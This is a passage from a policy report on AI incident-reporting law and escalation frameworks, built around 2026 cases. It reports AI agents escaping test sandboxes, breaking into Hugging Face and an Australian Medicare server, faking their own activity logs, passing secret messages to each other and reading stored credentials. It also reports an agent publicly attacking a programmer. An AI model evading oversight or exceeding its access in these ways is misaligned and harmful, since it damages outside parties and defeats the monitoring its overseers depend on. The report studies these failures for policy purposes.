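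Requiring harm can delay or prevent reporting. If a thief copied the weights of the world's most capable model, the lab would have nothing to report under the first heading until somebody was hurt, and it might never learn of the injury. The 24-hour rule has a similar problem. It applies when a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, but three of the four kinds of incident exist only after someone has been harmed. If an agent were tampering with a hospital's systems but had not yet hurt anyone, its developer could argue that neither deadline had started.

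SB 53 encourages companies to report incidents involving models below its size threshold but does not require them to. Claude Haiku 4.5, the small model that sent the false tip to the Philadelphia police, may fall below that threshold.

A company that has to report an incident can do so in a paragraph. Cal OES must ask for the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the company was using the model internally. The law doesn't require logs, a cause or a list of victims. The state could learn more from a separate requirement that developers with over $500 million in annual revenue send Cal OES summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. The summaries are due every three months unless the developer specifies another reasonable schedule. They are the most likely way for California to learn of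 a danger before it hurts anyone.

The final version of New York's RAISE Act, signed in March 2026, is weaker than the law the legislature originally wanted. It cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. California's cap is $1 million per violation. New York kept a shorter reporting deadline than California's and gave the new office power to make rules (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Only the state can enforce the act, because it gives private parties no right to sue (IRMI).

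A shorter reporting deadline has no effect on incidents that fall outside the legal definition. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) found that no breakout so far had clearly met the definition the three states share.

### The European Union

Article 55 of the AI Act requires companies to track, document and report serious incidents, along with possible measures to correct them. It covers "general-purpose models with systemic risk", and the act presumes that models trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold, fall into this category. The AI Office can seek fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. For a large lab, the maximum fine is far more than any American state could impose for one violation.

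"Without undue delay" is vague, but the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) sets specific deadlines for its signatories. They have two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach (BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*). They have 10 days to report a death and 15 to report serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. The period starts when the company becomes aware of the incident, even if it only reasonably suspects that its model was the cause (ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025)).

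Signatories then send updates every four weeks until they have resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. Future of Life Institute (2025) lists what these reports must cover, including the chain of events, the people affected, the model's part in the incident and the root cause. Companies that prefer not to sign may show compliance with the act in other ways, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

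The weak point is the definition of a serious incident. DLA Piper (2025) quotes it as covering incidents that lead to death or serious harm to health, "serious and irreversible" disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. It doesn't clearly cover a break-in that causes none of these. The Commission's guidelines do count cybersecurity breaches, but Fischer and Presta point out that the guidelines aren't binding. The five-day deadline therefore depends on a voluntary code and on guidance that a company could challenge in court.

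Article 73 creates a separate reporting duty for providers of high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. It was due to start in August 2026. In July the EU postponed most of the rules for such systems to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover (Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026)). According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the new dates apply to sections 1 to 3 of the act's Chapter III. Article 73 is in a different chapter, so the delay does not formally cover it. But section 1 contains the test for whether a system is high-risk, and until that test applies, the reporting duty covers almost no systems.

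### The Hugging Face breach under the two laws

On 10 August Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, told state legislators at a hearing that the breach "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local. Nobody had been hurt and the damage was far below $1 billion, which ruled out the first three kinds of incident and left only deception.

KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reported that SB 53 expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. That reading seems too broad, because the exclusion covers tests designed to provoke deception and OpenAI was testing hacking skill. Arnold and Llerena, writing in July, thought the breach arguably fell outside the exclusion. They were less sure that the agents had deceived OpenAI, because public reports did not show whether the agents had tried to hide their actions.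 Better evidence came in late August, when outside investigators from METR and Redwood Research reported that the agents had left each other secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs.

The hardest condition to meet is a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Arnold and Llerena considered the breach far from mass injury or billion-dollar damage. One could argue the opposite, since about 700 agents joined an attack on an outside company that nobody had told them to attack. But a lab deciding whether to file will naturally prefer the reading that doesn't require it to. Arnold and Llerena mainly object that a company has to answer these questions before it reports, even though officials need the report to answer them.

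OpenAI notified the EU, but it is unclear whether it had to. The definition is narrow, and the AI Act also exempts research, testing and development of models that are not yet on the market. Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, concluded that the breach probably falls outside the reporting rules for this reason, and the model that did most of the damage was unreleased. However, European DIGITAL SME Alliance's *After an AI broke into Hugging Face* notes that the second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, was already on sale in Europe. The exemption also does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and MLex (2026) reported that nobody knows how this applies to a model that escapes. It is unclear whether an accidental attack on a third party's servers counts as research or as a real-world test.

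OpenAI had good reasons to file a report anyway. It had signed the Code, which sets a five-day deadline for reporting cybersecurity breaches. Hugging Face had already announced the attack, and the AI Office was about to gain the power to seek fines. OpenAI worked out on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible, so a report would have been due by 25 July. The Financial Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* reports that, according to Commission officials, both companies told them of their incidents before going public. OpenAI went public on 21 July, so at least its first notice was well within the deadline.

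OpenAI was less forthcoming about other incidents. In September a Commission spokesperson confirmed that the company had filed no formal report on its agents' activity at the software repository RubyGems, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. News outlets disagree about whether OpenAI reported the German wiki incident. The Next Web, citing Reuters, reported that the Commission had confirmed receiving a report about it, but Euractiv wrote a few days later that OpenAI had not reported it. Euractiv inferred that the company reads "serious incident" narrowly. That reading is defensible in the wiki case, since nobody has demonstrated measurable harm, but under it the EU would hear about little more than California does.

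### The federal position

In October 2026, after Anthropic disclosed the visa applications and the Philadelphia tip, the White House's Super Intelligence Force announced that developers must disclose incidents immediately and move quickly to remedy any harm. Days later, as Hoefer describes, it asked Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, to design a process for labs to report breaches, hacks and other incidents to federal officials.

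The announcement treats disclosure as compulsory, but as late as 30 November, Fischer and Presta found no federal law that clearly required companies to report breakouts. A lab that kept quiet would probably not be breaking the law, but it would risk angering the administration, which matters to companies that sell to the government. Labs also need to know which incidents to report and when the reporting period starts. "Immediately" could mean right after the first odd log entry or right after an investigation ends, and for the Hugging Face breach those dates are months apart.

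The most detailed federal advice is the set of ten voluntary practices that NIST, the NSA and CISA published on 16 October for organisations that train or test advanced agents. Seven of them concern preparing for incidents, detecting them, responding and recovering. The last three are about whom to tell:

- The operator notifies everyone whose systems an agent compromised, including those that were only a stepping stone to another target, and gives their responders timelines and transcripts.
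- It files any reports the law requires, including cybersecurity reports to CISA, and then voluntarily tells NIST's centre for advanced AI and the NSA's security centre about control incidents and near-misses.
- It publishes details, where appropriate, as early as feasible.

The agencies want voluntary reports to focus on what the agent did without permission and why, according to the National Law Review. An ordinary cybersecurity report would describe which systems the intruder entered and might leave out this information, which other labs need most. The review's lawyers expect the practices to become a benchmark for whether a company behaved reasonably, so courts and insurers may eventually give them some force.

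California could give federal guidance legal force sooner. SB 53 allows Cal OES to designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting standards are roughly as strict as the state's or stricter. A developer that chooses to follow the designated document but fails to do so violates state law. The October practices set no deadlines, so they probably don't qualify. A stricter document from Michael's process might qualify. If Cal OES designated it, a developer that chose to follow it would not have to send California a report.

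Two bills in Congress cover incident reporting, but neither has become law. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's announcement. It combines incident reporting with risk management, independent audits and continuing assessments of advanced AI developers (Buie-Moltz). A narrower Senate bill would require large suppliers of AI to the Pentagon to report security incidents within 72 hours (The Vanguard).

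### Proposals to widen the duty

GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, published in September 2026, makes seven recommendations for the American states and the EU. The cases of that summer show what each could have changed:

| Recommendation | What it could have changed in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Require reports of near-misses | OpenAI might have had to report its agents' takeover of an internal server on 5 July |
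| Cover training, evaluation and internal use | The duty to report the Hugging Face breach would not have depended on which models were on the market |
| Require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near-misses | OpenAI could not have set the limits of the inquiry |
| Require more reliable ways to trace agents to their operators | Hugging Face might have known within hours whose agents had attacked it |
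| Specify what data developers must preserve | Investigators could have counted on finding the same records at every lab |
| Try out safe harbours for early, candid reports | Labs would have had less to fear from describing their own mistakes |
| Require plans to fix failures, check that developers carry them out, and share the lessons | Other labs would not have had to rely on public announcements |

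The case for independent investigation is particularly strong. OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research examine the breach, and they learned a great deal, but only on OpenAI's terms. According to Mission Local, they looked only at the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI had noticed irregular activity in May. They also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, or how well it had investigated and repaired the failure. Their review could therefore show how the agents behaved, but not whether OpenAI should have stopped them. A regulator needs to know both to decide whether the lab can safely resume its tests.

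Investigators also need preserved evidence that the agents have not altered. The federal practices call for operators to keep whatever an investigation needs of the model weights, intermediate versions from training, test environments, network logs and records of blocked actions. The logs should be time-stamped and tamper-resistant, and people should verify the key facts, with cross-checks by models from a different family. These precautions are reasonable, since OpenAI's agents faked some of their own logs. But while the practices remain voluntary, they do not oblige a lab to keep a transcript.

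A duty to report near-misses is more contentious. It could, in principle, have produced a warning before the Hugging Face attack. After the server takeover of 5 July, a 72-hour deadline would have fallen on 8 July, three days before the attack began. A 15-day deadline would have fallen on 20 July, a week after the attack ended. Even the faster report might have achieved nothing, because an official with a one-paragraph notice would have had less information than OpenAI's own incident leaders, unless other labs had sent similar notices.

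The industry objects that a broad duty would bury the reports that matter and make companies less candid. The concern about volume is reasonable. OpenAI and Anthropic were reviewing tens of thousands of possible incidents in the autumn, while the AI Office's enforcement unit had 36 people when its powers began (The Next Web). If labs sent 20,000 reports in a year and each took an hour to read, reading them would take about a third of the unit's working time. If labs reported only the cases in which an agent had probably entered or changed someone else's system, and these were one in a hundred, reading them would take five people about a week.

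Candour is harder to protect, because labs may not disclose an incident if they expect to be investigated for it. The two labs that told the Commission about their break-ins are the two it is reportedly investigating. California exempts incident reports from its public records law, and under the Commission's template a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. But neither protection stops a regulator from acting on the facts in a report. Requiring every company to report would help a little, because companies that did so would no longer be volunteering for scrutiny that their silent rivals escape.

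Arnold and Llerena would require only brief reports for a wide range of events and detailed reports for a narrow range. A lab still containing an incident would send a simple notice first and the details later, and could report lesser events periodically, in anonymous and aggregated form. They would also set minimum standards for risk assessments, so that companies could not avoid reporting by assessing less. This tiered approach seems the best answer to the industry's objection, which is much stronger against a long form than a short one. The regulator would need the power to ask follow-up questions, because officials would learn only where to look from a short form.

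### What the recipient has to do

California requires Cal OES to set up a reporting channel, review the reports that developers submit and keep information about internal use secure. From 2027 it must also produce an anonymised, aggregated annual summary for the governor and legislature. If labs have filed no qualifying reports, the first summary will contain almost nothing. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law.

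SB 53 requires Cal OES to review incident reports from developers, but it sets no deadline for doing so and does not require the office to investigate, alert victims or warn other labs. Cal OES may pass a report to other state agencies or the federal government. Members of the public, including a company that has been attacked, can file reports through the same portal, but the office only "may" review those. The law therefore gives less weight to reports from the people most likely to notice an incident that the lab has missed.

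New York's new office must also set up a reporting channel and can use its rule-making power to ask for more detail. Davis Polk notes that the office may also accept federal standards in place of its own. Arnold and Llerena criticise some state laws for restricting what officials can share from labs' assessments of internal use. A state agency that learned of a national security threat from such an assessment might be unable to tell the federal officials best able to deal with it.

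The AI Office has much stronger powers, but it too decides when to use them. It can demand documents and, if the answers are insufficient, evaluate a model itself. It issued its first formal requests on 29 August, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. *AI must remain under human direction* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Euronews report that OpenAI and Anthropic were among the recipients, and that the office had judged the documents they volunteered insufficient. The questions cover security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. The requests came 39 days after OpenAI's announcement, which is fairly quick for a new regulator. However, GovAI points out that the EU rules don't require an independent investigation or routine sharing of the lessons with other developers.

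At the federal level, the ten practices are advice to operators and place no duty on the agencies that receive their reports. Michael's process could add such a duty, for instance by requiring an official to acknowledge each report and decide within a day whether other labs need to know.

Article 73 of the AI Act sets the clearest deadline for those who receive incident reports, giving a national authority seven days from receiving a report to take appropriate measures. It applies to high-risk systems, so it will have almost no practical effect until December 2027. Article 55 sets no such deadline for reports about frontier models.

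## Deciding which warnings to escalate

The agency or forum that receives reports of AI incidents has to sort them. A forum here is a standing arrangement through which labs, governments or both receive warnings, assess them and decide who does what. Most reports only need filing, in case something similar turns up later. Some describe a fault that other labs may have too, so those labs should hear about it. A few need several companies or governments to act together.

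Gomez and colleagues have published a detailed method for deciding when an incident needs an international response. Its three outcomes closely match the three piles. "Escalate" means countries need to coordinate, "alert" means others need information or help, and "discard" means no international response is needed.

### Eight criteria and three outcomes

Gomez and colleagues started with 27 considerations from AI laws, incident databases and the rules of other industries, and kept eight as separate criteria. An assessor takes them in order:

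1. Did AI help cause the incident? The assessor also records how confident the answer is.
2. Does the incident fall in an area that existing regulation excludes, such as military use? The framework adds no exclusions of its own.
3. Did a model help someone towards a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, did someone steal a model's weights, or did the developer lose control of a model?
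4. Does the incident share a root cause with others in a set period? If so, the assessor judges the whole group as one incident from here on.
5. What kind of harm has occurred, and has it reached Level 4 (severe) or Level 5 (catastrophic)?
6. Does containing the incident require international coordination?
7. Does permanent damage in one country have effects in others?
8. Did a narrowly averted incident reveal a weakness that other systems or countries share?

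The assessor discards an incident if AI played no part in it or if it is in an excluded area. Meeting the third criterion is enough for the assessor to escalate an incident, even if nobody has been hurt. The assessor also escalates incidents whose harm is at Level 4 or above and spreads across borders. The assessor issues an alert for an incident that matters across borders but falls short of Level 4, or for a near-miss that reveals a shared weakness, and discards the rest. The paper's summary of these rules leaves out the seventh criterion, irreversible harm, although it contributed to the decision to escalate some of the paper's test cases.

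The considerations they dropped include intent, because responders can rarely establish it early, and novelty, because it doesn't justify escalation by itself.

### The test on ten incidents

Gomez and colleagues then tried the framework on ten cases, chosen to cover the four severe risks in the EU's Code of Practice (weapons, hacking, large-scale manipulation and loss of control) and newer problems such as poisoned training data. For each case, they asked whether the framework would have led to escalation, at which step, and on what evidence available at the time. They also varied details, such as the number of countries affected, to see when the result would change.

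| Case | Result |
|---|---|
| A Chinese-linked group used Claude Code to spy on infrastructure in several countries | Escalate |
| Users of the chatbot Grok made sexualised images of people without consent, about 6,700 an hour at the peak | Escalate |
| A platform for AI agents exposed a database with 1.5 million access tokens | Alert |
| Large numbers of chatbot users showed signs of psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking | Escalate |
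| A coding agent researched and publicly attacked a programmer who had rejected its work | Alert |
| Indian authorities stopped an alleged plot to use the poison ricin; nobody confirmed that AI was involved | Discard |
| The Israeli military reportedly used AI to identify targets | Discard |
| OpenAI did not alert the authorities about a user who later carried out a school shooting | Discard |
| Russian military intelligence funded fake news made with generative AI | Escalate |
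| A Russian-linked network of over 280 websites planted disinformation in AI training data | Escalate |

The framework worked best on sudden, severe incidents in which AI's role was clear. The espionage campaign triggered immediate escalation, although hacking for a state is not one of the third criterion's three conditions.

The framework had more trouble with harm that builds up from many small events. Nobody can tell whether a user would have become ill without one particular chatbot conversation. Assessors could judge the total harm by grouping the conversations, and they did the same with the Grok images. Gomez and colleagues count both cases as correctly caught at the severity step. But that step requires Level 4, and they report that neither case got above Level 3 in any single category of harm. Each scored Level 3 in several categories, and the scale has no way to combine those scores.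 If the Level 4 requirement were applied strictly, both cases would have been alerts, leaving three escalations instead of five.

The scale was part of the problem because it has no category that fits distress, emotional dependence or loss of dignity well, and it doesn't factor in whether the people harmed are children or already ill.

Two of the decisions to discard a case are also questionable. In the ricin case, uncertainty about AI's role ended the assessment before it reached the criterion on weapons. That criterion exists for cases where waiting is dangerous, but an assessor reaches it only after settling AI's role, which may take weeks. The school shooting was discarded because ChatGPT could have helped detect the attacker but did not cause the attack. That makes sense for a framework about harm from AI, but a forum of labs should still share the case because every lab with a chatbot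 has to decide when to call the police.

The test cannot show how well the framework would work in practice. The people who designed it also chose the cases, applied the criteria and judged whether the answers were right, and they knew how most of the cases had turned out. Nearly all ten cases were prominent enough to be in an incident database, so the results are little guide to how often the framework would raise an alarm over something trivial. They also don't show whether two officials would put the same report in the same category. Gomez and colleagues acknowledge that other assessors might judge differently, and suggest exercises involving several organisations. A harder test would be to give officials and lab engineers the same fifty first-day reports, most of them trivial, and compare how each person sorted them.

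### Four ways that rules miss incidents

The cases also exposed weaknesses in existing law, mainly the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53. The first weakness is waiting for confirmed harm before acting. Gomez and colleagues would escalate earlier when there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely without intervention, and no single party can see both the danger and the harm. The theft of a powerful model's weights could easily meet all three conditions.

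Rules also miss incidents when they are applied to one event at a time. A single Grok image might rate 2 or 3 for severity, but Gomez and colleagues rate the millions of images together at 4 or 5. CNA reported that OpenAI kept quiet about the German wiki partly because the activity resembled earlier cases. Under a rule that groups related events, that resemblance would instead be a reason to look more closely.

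Some thresholds are almost impossible to apply. To decide whether an incident breached EU laws protecting fundamental rights, a lab would need a list of all the relevant obligations, a test for whether the incident breached each one, and signs of a breach that it could detect in its own data. *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?* (Gomez and Machado) suggests agreeing on measurable substitutes before an incident happens. By contrast, SB 53's figures for catastrophic harm are easy to understand, but a breach that caused documented psychological harm among 10,000 users could fall well below them.

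The last weakness is treating continuing harm as a single event. OpenAI has estimated that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or roughly 500,000 people, show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking. The problem has no start date or end and is always present in many countries, so it would trigger a rule for cross-border incidents either permanently or never, depending on whether the rule counts it as an incident.

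For harms like this, Gomez and colleagues propose monitoring against a tolerance, much as a bank expects some fraud every month and escalates when losses exceed an agreed level. Labs would first agree on categories of harm, then measure them continuously and set the level or rate of change that requires a report. Even agreeing on the categories would take some work. Anthropic studied 1.5 million conversations for "disempowerment potential", roughly the risk that a chatbot distorts a user's own beliefs or choices. It found severe cases in fewer than 1 in 1,000 conversations, and the rate was rising, but nobody can compare that figure with OpenAI's.

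Tolerances are a good way to notice change. If the share of ChatGPT users at risk each week rose from 0.07% to 0.09%, about 140,000 more people would be affected, and no individual case would reveal the increase. But tolerances also make the starting level look acceptable, and half a million people at risk each week may already be too many. Someone other than the lab should therefore set the tolerance.

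Better escalation rules will not help if nobody has the data to apply them. Investigative journalists, intelligence agencies and media auditors identified the Russian influence campaigns. Gomez and colleagues say that even pooling data from every AI developer would not have revealed the campaigns. A forum that hears only from labs will miss incidents like these.

### Older rules from health and finance

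The International Health Regulations, which bind nearly every country, contain a much shorter test. Under Annex 2, a government that learns of an outbreak or similar event considers four questions, set out in WHO's *Decision instrument for the assessment and notification of events*:

- Is the public health impact serious?
- Is the event unusual or unexpected?
- Is there a significant risk of international spread?
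- Is there a significant risk of restrictions on international travel or trade?

If the answer to any two questions is yes, the government must notify the World Health Organization (WHO) within 24 hours of making the assessment. Under the 2005 text, governments must report even one case of smallpox, wild poliovirus, a new subtype of human influenza or SARS without going through the questions, according to WHO's *IHR brief 2*. They must always go through the questions for a second group of diseases, which includes cholera and plague.

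Gomez and colleagues modelled their third criterion on the list of four diseases in WHO's *Annex 2 of the International Health Regulations (2005)*. The list works for disease partly because a laboratory can usually confirm a case of smallpox, and the annex links to a case definition for each disease. "Loss of developer control" has no such definition. It could mean that an agent opened a forbidden web page for a second, or that nobody can switch the agent off.

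Annex 2 also has no option to discard an event. A government that answers yes to fewer than two questions does not notify WHO "at this stage" and has to reassess when it learns more. AI forums should copy this rule, because the cause of an AI incident often becomes clear only after several days. The ricin case would then stay open until someone found out whether a chatbot had helped.

Notifying WHO under Annex 2 does not commit anyone to a joint response, because WHO decides separately whether there is an international emergency. The threshold for notification can therefore be low. Gomez and colleagues put both decisions into one sequence, so their threshold for "escalate" needs to be higher.

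The EU's rules for banks and other financial firms deal better with repeated small failures. Under the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1772* (2024), a computer incident is "major", and a firm must report it, if it affects critical services and also meets one of two conditions. Either someone has maliciously broken in and could have caused a loss of data, or the incident crosses at least two other thresholds. These include:

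- more than 10% of the clients using the service, or more than 100,000 clients, affected
- a duration of more than 24 hours
- an impact in at least two EU countries
- costs above €100,000

A firm can count most of these quickly, and must estimate client numbers and costs when it cannot count them. A bank would have to report an intrusion into its critical systems without waiting to learn whether the intruder had taken anything.

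Smaller incidents count together as one major incident if they happened at least twice within six months, have the same apparent root cause, and would jointly qualify as major. Because the cause only has to be apparent, a firm can group incidents without first proving it. Firms check for such groups every month. The Commission reasons that repeated small failures can point to serious weaknesses in how a firm manages risk. The EU's wider cybersecurity rules use the same six-month test but require the incidents to jointly cause enough financial loss, according to Springlex's *Article 4 Recurring incidents* (2024).

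Grouping might have helped OpenAI connect its early warnings. Staff noticed agents exchanging messages through an internal server in late May and again on 27 June, so a review at the end of June would have covered two events with the same apparent cause. The server takeover discovered on 5 July would have been a third, but OpenAI handled the three events separately. Monthly reviews would still be too slow for AI agents. The attack on Hugging Face began only six days after the takeover was discovered, so a lab should compare each new alert with earlier ones as it arrives.

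The financial rules only group incidents within one firm. They would have grouped Anthropic's three break-ins of July 2026 with each other, but not with Meta's and Google's, even though all of them came from the same contractor's test environment. Only a forum that receives reports from several labs can make that connection.

### The Hugging Face breach on 16 and 21 July

The answers below are the author's own, reached by applying the two instruments to the Hugging Face breach using only what the public knew on each date. On 16 July, Hugging Face knew that an AI agent had broken in, but not which model was involved or whether customers were affected. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) announced that its own models had broken in during a test.

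| Criterion | 16 July | 21 July |
|---|---|---|
| 1. AI a cause | Yes, though the model is unknown | Yes |
| 2. Excluded area | No sign of one | Disputable, since this was a test |
| 3. Weapons, stolen weights or lost control | Unknown | Yes, lost control |
| 4. Shared root cause | Unknown | Unknown; OpenAI had not yet disclosed the earlier signs |
| 5. Harm at Level 4 or above | Probably not | Probably not |
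| 6. International coordination needed for containment | Probably not | Probably not |
| 7. Irreversible harm across borders | No evidence | No evidence |
| 8. Near-miss revealing a shared weakness | Yes | Yes |
| Result | Alert | Escalate |

On 20 July, the OECD labelled the breach an AI incident in its incident monitor entry, *Autonomous AI Agent Breaches Hugging Face Infrastructure* (2026). The entry does not mention OpenAI, so this first classification did not depend on knowing whose agent it was.

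The answer to the eighth criterion on 16 July is yes, following how Gomez and colleagues treated the exposed database, where the harm was limited but could have been much worse. Many other organisations use the models and datasets that Hugging Face distributes. Hugging Face found no sign that the agent had tampered with the public ones, but an intruder with that much access might have tried. Other platforms that process files from strangers could have similar weaknesses.

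The escalation on 21 July rests entirely on the third criterion. OpenAI's models reached the internet by exploiting an unknown flaw in the software meant to limit them, which is a loss of control on any ordinary reading. The term could arguably cover only models the developer still cannot stop, and Hugging Face had already ended the activity on its own systems. Gomez and colleagues, in their test on ten cases, listed the agent that attacked a programmer under "loss of control" and still gave it only an alert. On that narrower reading, the breach would remain an alert on 21 July.

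The second criterion might have led a forum to discard the breach on learning that it came from a test. The framework adopts existing legal exclusions, so the forum could have used the EU's exemption for research, though that exemption may not have applied here. Learning more about an incident should not move it from "alert" to "discard" when the danger to outsiders is the same.

For AI incidents, "spread" in the health questions means similar attacks on other organisations, and "restrictions" means governments or companies cutting off a service. On 16 July the seriousness was still unknown and there was no sign of restrictions. But the event was unusual, since Hugging Face called it different from anything it had handled before, and there was a real risk of spread, because the attacker was unidentified and its control system could move between public services. Those two yes answers would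 be enough to require notification. By 21 July there was a good case for a third yes, since OpenAI itself was calling the incident unprecedented.

So the health questions would have required notification five days before the AI framework reached "escalate". Much of the difference comes from novelty, which Gomez and colleagues dropped. Novelty is useful on the first day, when responders may know little except that the incident is unlike any they have seen. It will become less useful as attacks by agents become common.

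An alert on 16 July might have been enough if it had included a request for every lab to check whether its agents had been in contact with Hugging Face. On 19 July, OpenAI's agents read 956 secrets (such as passwords and access keys) from one of the company's own stores, after a monitoring tool had raised an alarm but before staff began stopping the tests. A search that started on 16 July could have prevented that.

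### False alarms and overload

A forum would usually have to consider many breaches at once. Labs were reportedly reviewing tens of thousands of episodes in September 2026, including successful and unsuccessful attempts to get round limits, according to Mills (2026), in *Scoop*. Some came from tests in which researchers were trying to make models misbehave, and most were not known to have hurt anyone. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company was working through "petabytes of agent activity logs", Asianet Newsable reported.

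There are many warnings partly because labs run so many tests. In one kind of test, where Claude Opus 5.5 could finish the task only by escaping its test environment, it tried to escape in 1.5% of runs. At that rate, a million such runs would produce 15,000 attempts. OpenAI's planned triggers for escalation include attempts to get around a boundary. Every such attempt would go to senior staff without the severity levels that the company says it will add.

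Serious incidents are much rarer. The roughly 141,000 test runs that Anthropic first reviewed included three break-ins. Suppose an automatic filter catches all three and wrongly flags 1% of the other runs. It produces about 1,410 false alarms, so only one flag in 471 is a real break-in. Even with a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, only one flag in 48 is real. An official who has opened forty false alarms in a row may not read the next flag carefully.

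Grouping warnings reduces this problem and also catches harm that builds slowly. If 15,000 escape attempts have a dozen causes, a forum needs a dozen reports, each giving the number of attempts, the suspected cause and the worst example. EU financial firms already report recurring incidents in aggregate, under Springlex's *Article 3 Recurring ICT-related incidents* (2025). Each group should be sent wherever its worst example would go. OpenAI's agents were typically only cheating on a test, so a summary of their typical behavior would have hidden the attack on Hugging Face.

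The forum should also tolerate far more false alarms for alerts than for escalations. Under the cost-loss rule, much weaker evidence can justify asking five labs to search their logs than asking them all to stop testing. A single severity scale makes this hard because it ranks incidents by how bad they are and leaves out the burden of the proposed action. OpenAI's disclosure tracks don't help either, because other labs may need to hear that same day about a case that will take months to investigate.

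Someone also has to check the reports that were filed rather than escalated, because mistakes there are the least likely to be noticed. If a forum files 20,000 reports, rereads 200 of them at random and finds no mistakes, it can be about 95% confident that it misfiled fewer than 1.5%, which could still be almost 300 reports. Rereading every filed report in which an agent touched a system outside the lab would probably find more of the serious mistakes, because most of the known victims in 2026 were outside the labs.

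## What happens when a government receives a warning

Rules for sorting warnings help only once someone has opened the message. At 2.42 am on Thursday 10 September 2026, OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs the public health insurance scheme Medicare, to report that one of its models had got into the server behind a Medicare statistics website. Nobody at the agency noticed the email until Friday afternoon, and the Prime Minister's office did not hear about the breach until 19 September. Information Age, the magazine of the Australian Computer Society, compiled this timeline from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that Katy Gallagher, the minister for government services, tabled in parliament on 23 November after a senator asked for them.

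### The 83 days before the email

In June, OpenAI was training and testing an experimental model that lacked some of the safeguards in its public products. One of the model's tasks was to find out how much the Australian government spends per person on medicines for skin conditions, according to IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026). The model first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. Early on 19 June, Australian time (most press reports say 18 June), it turned to the Medicare portal and found that it could send commands to the server through the public page without a password. It read internal files and wrote a small test file. The portal holds aggregate figures for researchers, and OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached patients' records.

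Services Australia did not notice the intrusion. OpenAI found the intrusion only when it searched old test runs after the Hugging Face attack, and its security team had recorded it by 12 August. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026) reported that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, later agreed that Australia might not have discovered the breach without the company's email.

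OpenAI waited another 29 days before sending that email. It attributed the delay to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. OpenAI could have sent the email before establishing some of those facts. Services Australia mainly needed to know that its public page accepted commands from strangers, and that was probably clear from the agent's logs well before OpenAI finished investigating.

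The company also had a better way to tell the government during those weeks than by email. Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, went to California in early September to meet Sam Altman and other technology executives, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Australia data breach reinforces PM Albanese’s AI safeguards push* (2026). HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that he met Altman about a week before the email. Altman may not have known about the breach by then, but his security team had recorded it about three weeks earlier.

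### Switching off the portal

OpenAI emailed an address that members of the public use to report security weaknesses. Gallagher said that staff checked the inbox once a day and that it attracted hoaxes, according to Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*. The agency's staff found the email in their "daily sweep" at 2.12 pm on Friday, 35½ hours after it arrived early on Thursday, so Thursday's sweep either missed it or didn't happen.

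Services Australia's operations centre works around the clock, but its cybersecurity analysts did not check whether the weakness was real until Monday night, after the weekend had passed. On Tuesday 15 September, with the help of penetration testers (specialists who attack a system with its owner's permission), the agency confirmed the flaw and escalated the incident, rating its impact as "low". At 5.26 pm the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), the country's cyber-intelligence agency, heard about it. At 6 pm Services Australia took the portal offline.

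By then the flaw had been open for at least 88 days. HeadTopics reported that Tony Burke, the home affairs minister, has said attackers used to take about two and a half years to exploit a weakness after somebody detected it, and now take about 10 hours. If he is right, the time OpenAI's email sat unread was by itself more than three times what an attacker might have needed. No other attack through this flaw has come to light.

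### Telling ministers

On Wednesday 16 September, Services Australia decided that its security chief, Garrett McDonald, would brief Gallagher's office the next day as part of a "regular catchup". On the day her advisers heard, Gallagher asked for an urgent formal meeting, which she held on Friday. On Saturday 19 September, her team informed the offices of Prime Minister Anthony Albanese, Marles and four other ministers. The National Office of Cyber Security and the national cyber security coordinator also heard that day.

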